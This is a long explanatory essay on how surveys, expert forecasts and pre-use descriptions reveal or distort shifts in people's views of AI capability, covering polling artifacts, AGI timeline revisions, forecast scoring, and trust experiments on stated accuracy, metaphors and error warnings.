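In the AIMS survey, agreement that AI may be harmful to "me personally" rose by 8 points between 2021 and 2023. Most of that rise must have come from something other than trying ChatGPT, such as news coverage. A Pew poll a few weeks before the 2023 survey found that 14% of adults had used ChatGPT. If those users had caused the whole rise, their agreement would have had to increase by 8/0.14, or 57 points, from about 51% to an impossible 108%. Even if 20% of adults had used it by then, agreement among users would have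 had to rise by 40 points.

Some of that "something other" may still be first exposure, because many people first saw ChatGPT in a news report or a friend's screenshot. But over the same months, Blake Lemoine made his claims about LaMDA, OpenAI released GPT-4, and well-known academics and executives signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. Someone who read about ChatGPT's essays and then about the letter might have become more worried because of either. AIMS has one wave before all these events and one after, so it can't separate their effects.

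Differences between samples can be as large as the changes that pollsters want to explain. In a May 2026 survey for Elon University, Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, only 49% had told Pew that they used chatbots at all. So many people are unlikely to have started in three months, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two organisations recruited participants and defined use. Using Pew's figure as the "before" and Elon's as the "after" would show a surge in use that may not have happened.

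The same question can also get different answers from different samples. When the AIMS supplement repeated a question from the polling company YouGov about whether AI might end the human race, 51.5% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's own poll. People who are interested in technology may be keener to answer a survey about AI, and weighting a sample by age, income and education doesn't guarantee that it contains the right share of them.

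Wording and answer options also affect survey results. In the 2023 AIMS wave, 23.8% of people said AI could never be sentient and 38.0% weren't sure. When the same survey asked the same people to guess how many years it would take, with no "not sure" option, only 10.0% chose "never". If a pollster had asked the first question in 2021 and the second in 2023, the difference would have looked like a large drop in public doubt.

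Comparing users with non-users in one poll avoids the problem of news, since both groups live through the same events. But people choose whether to become users, so the two groups can differ in their opinion of AI before either has tried it. Suppose 100 people have never used a chatbot, and half would rate AI's capability 70 out of 100 while the other half would rate it 40. A chatbot comes out, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second try it, and nobody changes their mind. The 50 users now give an average rating of (40 × 70 + 10 × 40)/50 = 64, while the 50 non-users give (10 × 70 + 40 × 40)/50 = 46. The poll would show a gap of 18 points even though using the chatbot had no effect on the ratings.

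Chatbot users differ from non-users in many ways. Most Americans aged 50 and older don't use chatbots (Pew Research Center, *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots*, 2026), so a comparison that ignores age may mistake a difference between generations for an effect of use. Researchers can adjust for age, but not fully for curiosity or for having a job where a chatbot is useful.

Interviewing the same people before and after a release prevents changes in the sample from affecting the results. Opinions may still shift because of news coverage or whatever led some people to start using the chatbot. Someone may start using it in March because a colleague raved about it in February, and that praise alone could have raised their opinion of it.

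### An experiment that would isolate it

To isolate the effect of first use, researchers would have to randomly assign who uses a chatbot. They could recruit people who had never used one, describe 20 tasks, and ask them to estimate the chance that a particular model would succeed at each. A random half would then use that model for an hour while the others did something unrelated. Everyone would repeat their estimates after the hour and again a month later, and then the second group would get access.

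Both groups would hear the same news, and random assignment would make them similar in curiosity, age and everything else apart from chance differences. The effect of first use would be the change in the group that used the model minus the change in the group that didn't. The researchers would also run the model many times on each task, under the conditions they had described to participants, so that they could tell learning from distortion. The results might look like this:

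| | Average estimate before | Average estimate after a month | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the model | 50% | 66% | 60% |
| Did not use it yet | 50% | 54% | 60% |

In this invented example, news and other outside influences raised estimates by 4 points, and first use raised them by another 12. People who used the model ended up 6 points too high on average and those who didn't ended up 6 points too low, so first use changed the direction of the average error but not its size. An ordinary before-and-after poll of users would have shown a 16-point rise, but would not have shown whether they had learned something or been overly impressed.

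Some people won't follow their coin-flip assignment. If only 60% of the first group used the model, the researchers should still compare the full groups, because those who didn't use it may have been the most sceptical. A 12-point difference between the full groups would then imply an effect of 12/0.6, or 20 points, on those who used the model, provided that the invitation alone changed nobody's opinion and nobody in the second group started using it early.

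Roughly 400 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, if individual estimates typically vary by about 25 points around the average. Recruiting them would be more difficult because most non-users say they aren't interested. The researchers would have to pay them, and the results might not apply to people who would refuse even then. To study exposure to a new model rather than a first chatbot, a company could give access by lottery to people on its waiting list. It could ask everyone on the list for estimates before the draw and again a month later, then compare the winners with the people still waiting.

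In experiments described earlier, the parents who judged Dewey and the people who bid to use a diagram tool saw randomly assigned mistakes, so the researchers could compare the effects of different first exposures. But every participant saw the tool, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect of seeing it compared with not seeing it.

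## Reading expert forecasts that moved after a release

AI researchers first encountered ChatGPT at the same time as everyone else, and surveys from before and after its release show how their forecasts changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The surveys received 738 responses in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and 2,778 in October 2023, after GPT-4 was also out. Forecasts differ from judgments of what a model can do today, but the two are connected, because someone who overrates a new model will usually think that less work remains before machines can do everything.

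The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the researchers defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A different group of respondents forecast the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

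| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found that the average reached 50% in 2047. Individual answers varied widely, so 2047 is not a date most respondents agreed on. The same average curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

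Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. On the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved 1.0 year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

The forecast for HLMI moved more than the forecasts for individual tasks partly because HLMI was further away. It was about 37 years away according to the 2022 survey and 24 according to the 2023 one, so the remaining time shrank by 35%. If the remaining time for a task 8 years away had shrunk by the same proportion, it would have fallen to 5.2 years. Because about 1.2 years passed between the surveys, the expected date would have moved only 1.6 years earlier. For a task 6 years away, it would have moved 0.9 years. Respondents in 2023 expected all but six of the 39 tasks in their survey within ten years, so an average shift of one year is roughly in proportion to the 13-year shift for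 HLMI.

The 11 tasks whose forecast dates moved later are harder to explain this way. So is the change since the 2016 survey. By 2023, 15 of the 18 tasks from that survey had later forecast dates, even though the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier.

### Wording, overreaction or late correction

The dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities, a wider gap than the shift in forecasts that followed ChatGPT.

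The roughly 70-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is even stranger, because machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Respondents thought about four particular occupations before they forecast full automation, which may have made it seem more distant. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

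These effects make 2047 a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive, but they explain less of the change since 2022, because both surveys used both forms of the question. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Among people who named years, the change was statistically significant for HLMI (p = 0.0001) and for full automation (p = 0.0052). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers had changed the order and flow of some questions, so wording can't be ruled out completely as a cause. The full automation forecast also looks erratic, since it moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 while the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier.

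The wider sample doesn't explain the change either. The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal. But authors from the original two conferences made up 58% of the 2023 respondents, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. Nationality could matter more. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. But even if the first sample had included none of these people and the second had included only them, the date would have moved by only about 11 years.

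Neither survey shows whether any individual changed their mind. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, came closer by resurveying people in 2019 who had answered the 2016 survey. The 49 whose answers they could match had moved their combined 50% date from 2062 to 2076. New respondents in 2019 gave 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the whole 2016 sample. The matched group's 14-year shift was not statistically significant, so a small group's forecast can move that far without any clear cause.

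Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite of the pattern that followed ChatGPT's release. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast for an AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, while the forecast for HLMI did not change. They suggest that advances in language models explain the shift in the novel forecast. Experts can thus revise their forecast for one task without revising their forecast for AI in general.

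If the 13-year shift was an overreaction to a vivid product, forecasts should have moved back toward later dates once the excitement faded. No later survey of comparable size had tested this by early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved 22 years earlier, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Metaculus forecasters may have overreacted too, but by then they had had over two years after first using ChatGPT to revise their forecasts.

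There is better evidence for a late correction. Language models improved greatly between 2016 and 2022, yet the HLMI date moved by one year. In 2023, 60% of the researchers said that their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts had already put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050, so the 2047 date wasn't especially radical.

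A shift in forecasts after a release can include both late correction and overreaction. ChatGPT may have made researchers notice evidence they had neglected, and some of them may then have revised their forecasts too far. Comparing the forecasts with what happened is a better way to distinguish the two.

### Scoring the forecasts

In October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. Both had happened by November 2026. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released its AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that October. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

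An event can arrive before its 50% date without proving the forecast wrong. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% date 27 years away would imply a probability of 1 − 0.5^(3/27), or about 7%, that the event would happen within three years, and a date 22 years away would imply about 9%. The respondents may not have assumed a constant yearly chance, but they clearly considered such early success unlikely. On these two questions, researchers who had already seen ChatGPT still expected much slower progress than AI went on to make.

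The survey's respondents also expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, sooner than it could prove a publishable theorem. Most people would also find the theorem harder, so the respondents may have put it later partly because they projected human difficulty onto machines. But the survey's worst misses don't show how accurate it was overall, and nobody can judge that until most of its 39 tasks have been scored.

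Forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also underestimated progress on programming. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys this panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

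The forecast was too low, but the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 of 15 runs from 15% to 58%, which only just excludes the experts' 14%. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The question also counted the highest score by any model, and the best of many scores on a short test tends to include some luck.

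The panel's forecasts for longer software tasks look low too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. METR measures how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, for a model to complete it with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress expected for the year had happened before the survey closed.

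Experts sometimes overestimate AI as well as underestimate it. The economists and machine learning experts who forecast the results of METR's 2025 trial predicted that programmers would save a lot of time with AI, but the programmers slowed down. Of the forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI scored, some were too high and others too low. Those forecasts came from a survey that the website AI Digest ran between November 2024 and January 2025. Most of its 421 respondents had a few years' experience in AI.

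| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

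An outdated starting figure explains only a small part of the error in the revenue forecast. The $4.7 billion starting figure was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total by December was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, closing less than a quarter of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. Revenue doesn't measure capability, but the error suggests that customers found more uses for the models than forecasters expected.

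Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across this table's four benchmarks and a fifth on machine learning research, about 81% of the ranges did, which is very good calibration on average. The share varied from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, it was only 58%. All the forecasts on a benchmark depend on the same result, so hundreds of ranges on five benchmarks provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

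### How forecasters reacted to o3

The FrontierMath forecast combines two groups that were wrong in opposite directions, which makes it look nearly perfect. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open. The best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to a reported 24%, already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

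According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3 and about 10 points too high after it. Forecasters overreacted, raising the median by about 40 points when 30 would have been right, but their error still shrank by about two thirds. A reader who dismissed the new forecasts as hype and kept the old ones would have been much less accurate.

Some of the overshoot came from a difference in testing. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI used its own tests for the final result, which often give lower scores. o3 scored at most 18.7% on those tests. Different people also answered before and after the announcement, so part of the 40-point difference between the two groups may have existed already.

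Success on these questions doesn't settle when HLMI will arrive, because people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about how much those scores matter for ordinary work. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) notes that their accuracy on benchmarks would naively suggest that the world is on course for that date. But people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about equally well.

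### The swing of 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive moved earlier after the first reasoning models, then later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recounts how o1 and o3 led many people in the AI industry to expect AGI within a few years, and how the mood reversed in the second half of 2025. The Metaculus median moved from July 2031 at the start of that year to November 2033 by January 2026.

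The Metaculus forecast had already reached 2033 by June 2025, so at least 18 months of the 28-month shift happened before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The release therefore doesn't explain the shift well, though many commentators treated GPT-5 as proof that progress had stalled.

Wiblin gives several technical reasons for the later dates. Companies had trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. People had hoped the skills would carry over to messier work such as organising an event, but they mostly didn't. More than two thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models longer to think, and there weren't enough computer chips to keep multiplying that time. The training was also very inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right.

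Mood probably contributed as well. In early 2025 the heads of the leading AI companies made bold predictions, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, got a great deal of publicity. Wiblin thinks the excitement somewhat exceeded what people actually believed. Even the scenario's writers expected a superhuman AI programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in their story.

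An index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks had been rising about twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in line with that faster trend. If the technical reasons were the full explanation, one would expect progress to have slowed instead. Wiblin isn't confident in the technical explanation either, since companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

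Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that the length of software task a model can complete with 80% reliability doubles every 170 days, and concludes that models would reach month-long tasks in about four years. That is 8.6 doublings, enough to go from 26 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. If the doubling time were four months instead, the same growth would take less than three years. A modest change in the estimated rate of progress can therefore move a forecast by more than a year, even if the forecaster's mood stays the same.

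The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had kept up the fast trend in METR's measurements and that both men had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5.

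Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an AI would need to manage, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. This estimate is rough because his full forecasting model is more complicated, but his impression of one AI model seems to account for a good part of his shift. Even if the impression was correct, it is a different kind of reason from a measured trend.

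In August 2026 the forecasts moved slightly earlier again. By then AI Futures Project had three forecasting methods that gave similar dates, one based on METR's measurements, one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and one on company revenue. The group finds this agreement somewhat encouraging, but acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

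Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows why a forecast given as a single date can hide what has changed. It predicts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed half the time on some programming tasks that would take a person years, but only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the corresponding task length is hours or days. Someone could therefore become much more optimistic about one kind of programming without expecting a model to run an office any sooner.

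### The same panel nine months later

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a better test of changing opinions, because it questions the same people more than once. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040. Their scale included level 7, a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

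| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

About 74% of participants ended within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The averages therefore rose slightly, even though a quarter of participants made large changes. Far fewer participants should have lowered their forecasts if a few months of impressive programming agents had led everyone to raise them.

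The small shift doesn't contradict the swing in AGI dates. The panel was forecasting AI's effect on society, and someone can push their expected date for AGI two years later without changing their view of 2040 much. The panel also answered this question only twice, so its members could have grown more pessimistic in autumn and recovered by spring without the results showing it.

The same survey put the median expert's date for AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster's at 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The question asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a discussion of the panel's first results, describes an earlier problem with a similar question. The institute had presented the average expert as giving a "rapid" scenario a 23% chance by 2030, but experts had predicted that 23%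 of panelists would choose that scenario as the best description of the world in 2030. Someone certain that progress would be slow could give the same answer if they expected 23% of their colleagues to choose the rapid one. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

### Individual changes of mind

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. That week he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had come to suspect that digital networks can learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. He had also been struck by a Google model's ability to explain jokes. His change of view combined an argument about how the systems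 work with an impression of one model's performance.

Hinton's opinion matters because he understands the technology, but his change of mind is a selected example, since researchers whose views were the same in May as in January made no headlines. On the 264-person panel, about 40 people sharply raised their forecasts and about 29 sharply lowered them, so a journalist could have written a convincing story about a shift in either direction by interviewing only one of those groups.

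Kokotajlo and Lifland are more informative because they have published their old forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives these median dates for AGI:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
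| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

By July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Lifland had already brought his forecast forward by ten years. He wrote then that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. His case supports the idea of a late correction, because he was responding to a failed forecast and not a popular product. Kokotajlo's median forecast fell to 2027 at about the time of ChatGPT's release, but he had also just joined OpenAI, so we can't tell from the record which of these affected him.

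Forecasters can also forget why they changed their forecasts. Lifland no longer knows exactly why he moved from 2050 to 2038, though he thinks GPT-4 and faster progress were probably involved. He attributes part of his move to 2035 in mid-2024 to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. That could be a good reason if those people knew something he didn't, but he may just have absorbed their mood. AI Futures Project describes the biggest remaining difference between the two men's forecasts, apart from their explicit assumptions, as a "vibes-level difference".

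Newspapers made the shift look larger than it was. Several compared the most likely year in the group's 2025 forecast with the median year in its new one. These two years can differ within a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 10% in each of the next three years, and smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances through 2030 add up to only 45%, so the median falls after 2030. A reporter who compared the two would announce a delay of more than three years, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

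### Questions to ask about a shift

If a headline says experts now expect AGI eight years sooner than they did last year, it helps to check first whether the same people answered both times. Suppose half of last year's respondents were academics who expected AGI in 2060 and half were company staff who expected it in 2035. The average was then 2047.5. If company staff make up 80% of respondents this year, the average falls to 2040, even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers who can't match individual respondents across years should at least report each group separately.

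Forecasts also have to answer the same question to be comparable. They may differ in how they define AGI, whether people named years or probabilities, and whether the published figure is a median or a most likely year. They may also rest on different assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they no longer allow for a government slowing it down. A reader who compares them with another group's forecast of what will actually happen may mistake a disagreement about politics for one about technology.

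For someone deciding how to use a model, forecasts about particular tasks are more useful than a date for AGI. If experts have moved AGI eight years closer, it helps to ask which tasks they now expect AI to do next year. An accountant could test an answer such as "reconciling a company's accounts with 95% accuracy". If the expected dates for specific tasks haven't changed at all, the shift may reflect a new feeling about AI more than new information.

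A good stated reason includes what evidence changed and how much it moved the forecast. "The doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4" is better than "the new model is amazing", because other people can check the measurement and redo the calculation. Forecasters should write the reason down at the time and reconsider it the next day. For example, one forecaster who commented on the April 2026 update soon corrected his own numbers and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection" (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

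Later accuracy is the hardest evidence to get, because a forecast that gives a 50% chance by 2047 can't be scored for decades. Forecasters can allow earlier checks by adding probabilities for the next year or two. When a forecast moves after a release, both the old and new versions should be scored, as Epoch AI did for o3. If the new version is closer to the outcome, forecasters learned something from the release, even if they moved their forecast too far.

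## Setting users' expectations before their first use

Before people try a model, they have usually read or heard something about it, such as an accuracy figure, a colleague's description, or a notice that it can make mistakes. Companies and teachers write many of these introductions, and researchers have tested how much they affect people's opinions. In most of the experiments, everyone used the same system and only the introduction differed, so it accounted for any difference in opinion. But a changed opinion isn't necessarily more accurate, and many of the experiments measured how much people trusted a system without measuring whether they trusted it at the right times.

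### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in 40 real speed dates would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, people saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some read beforehand that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large earlier set of speed daters, while others read no figure. The model's predictions were the same in every group. Halfway through, a screen showed people their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

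Before that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched from their own prediction to the model's. After the screen, it explained only 1.4%, but the effect was still statistically significant.

This lasting effect looks like anchoring, but it may be partly sound reasoning. Suppose a model was right on 450 of 500 earlier cases and then on 16 of 20 new ones. If all the cases are equally relevant, the best estimate of its accuracy is 466/520, or about 90%, so the new results should barely change a user's estimate. They should count for more if the new cases differ from the old ones, as a user's own work often differs from a company's test data.

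Yin and colleagues then varied the accuracy that people observed. In an experiment with 757 people, those who had seen the model get everything right still followed it more often if they had been told it was 90% accurate than if they had been told 60%. Among those who had seen it get only 55% right, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. In another experiment, with 1,042 people and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, both stated and observed accuracy affected how often people later followed the model.

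People also seemed to compare the model's record with their own. They generally trusted it more if it had done better than they had, unless its accuracy was far below the stated figure. That is a sensible way to decide whether to take advice, but these experiments measured only how often people followed the model, so they don't show whether people followed it when it was right.

Users who understand a system's stated accuracy may still rely on it inappropriately. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies helped people understand the stated accuracy, but that better understanding didn't necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately.

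### Preparing people for an imperfect assistant

Telling users how accurate a system is can lower their expectations without putting them off. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an email assistant that highlighted sentences in which someone asked for a meeting. People expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to ensure it would disappoint them. In studies with 150 and 400 participants, they tested three ways of preparing users: an indicator that stated the accuracy, examples of how the assistant recognised requests, and a control that let users make it highlight more or fewer sentences.

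Preparing users increased their satisfaction and acceptance when the assistant was tuned to avoid false alarms and therefore missed more requests. This is encouraging for the accuracy indicator, because the figure it gave was true. But greater acceptance of a system that is right half the time isn't always good for the user.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in using a single accuracy figure. Kocielnik and colleagues compared two versions of the assistant, both 50% accurate, and found that people thought the one that avoided false alarms was less accurate. The researchers suggest that this is because users could ignore a false alarm, but after a missed request they had to enter the meeting's date and time by hand.

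Suppose 50 of 100 emails contain a request. An assistant that flags every email and one that flags none are both 50% accurate, but only the first can save users any work. Designers should therefore tell users how many requests the assistant misses and how many of its flags are false alarms.

### Descriptions that imply high or low competence

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested descriptions that contained no figures. Participants planned a trip with what they believed was a travel chatbot, but trained customer-support workers typed the replies without knowing which description each participant had read. Depending on the group, the description compared the bot to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A fifth group read no comparison.

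The table shows average ratings, on 1-to-5 scales, from this experiment with 140 people and from a separate survey of 80 people who read a description of the bot but never used it.

| | Low competence (toddler, teenager) | High competence (executive, professional) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in trying it (survey) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
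| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

Khadpe and colleagues explain the reversal as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Ratings of the systems described as highly competent also rose with use, but by less, so the descriptions didn't cause outright disappointment.

A designer who wanted high ratings would have done best with a description that badly undersold the bot. In a second experiment, with 120 people, those who had read no comparison chose one after using the bot, and on average they placed its competence near that of a "recent graduate". Yet the average intention to keep using the bot was higher among people who had read "toddler" beforehand (4.42) than among those who had read "recent graduate" (3.45).

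Fewer people would try a system if its description were modest. Suppose 20 of 100 people try it after reading a modest description and 16 of them keep using it, while 60 try it after reading an ambitious description and 30 keep using it. The ambitious description leads to more regular users, although the other 30 people who try the system leave dissatisfied. With the modest description, 80 people never find out whether the system could have helped them.

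All the conversations in these experiments were short, and the hidden human workers performed well. A system that makes serious mistakes might not benefit from low expectations in the same way.

Technical details can also influence people who cannot check whether those details matter. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students feedback on a practice job interview, supposedly from an AI model. Half read that a graduate student had built a basic model using 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta had built an advanced one using 63 million news articles and over 100 interview transcripts. The researchers had produced all the feedback themselves, using the same method for both groups.

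Students who read the advanced description agreed more with the system's scores and more often moved their own earlier scores towards them. They also agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to apply it. Trust and willingness to use the system again didn't differ significantly between the groups. The study had six measures and few students, so the evidence is strongest for the first two results, which would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

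A company's funding is often a reasonable guide to how good its model is, but these students could judge the feedback directly against their own interviews. Chu and colleagues showed that the description raised the students' agreement with the feedback, but did not show that it helped them recognise good advice.

Introductions can also describe a system's motives. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied the effect of giving people such a description before they used a chatbot. Even if the description makes the chatbot seem more capable, it gives users no information about how often the chatbot's answers are right.

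### Warnings about AI errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples of one type and right about the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

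The first experiment split 175 students into three groups. One read that 20% of the AI system's recommendations were wrong, one read that 80% were correct, and one read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people, and the third, with 243, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included people who read the warning but had no help from the AI system. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample on which the AI system was always wrong.

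| Experiment | What people read | Errors with AI | Errors afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ significantly. The clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

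The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while people had the AI system's help. After that help ended, unwarned people did significantly worse than those who had never had AI, while warned people didn't. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning protected people.

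The figures didn't make people's estimates of the AI system's accuracy more accurate. Its true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers had rounded to 20%. In the first experiment, students given no figure estimated an error rate of 22% on average, those who read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who read "80% correct" estimated 35%. The "20% wrong" group made the fewest mistakes, even though its estimate was less accurate than that of the group given no figure. The message may have led them to look more carefully at the samples without improving their sense of how often the AI system failed.

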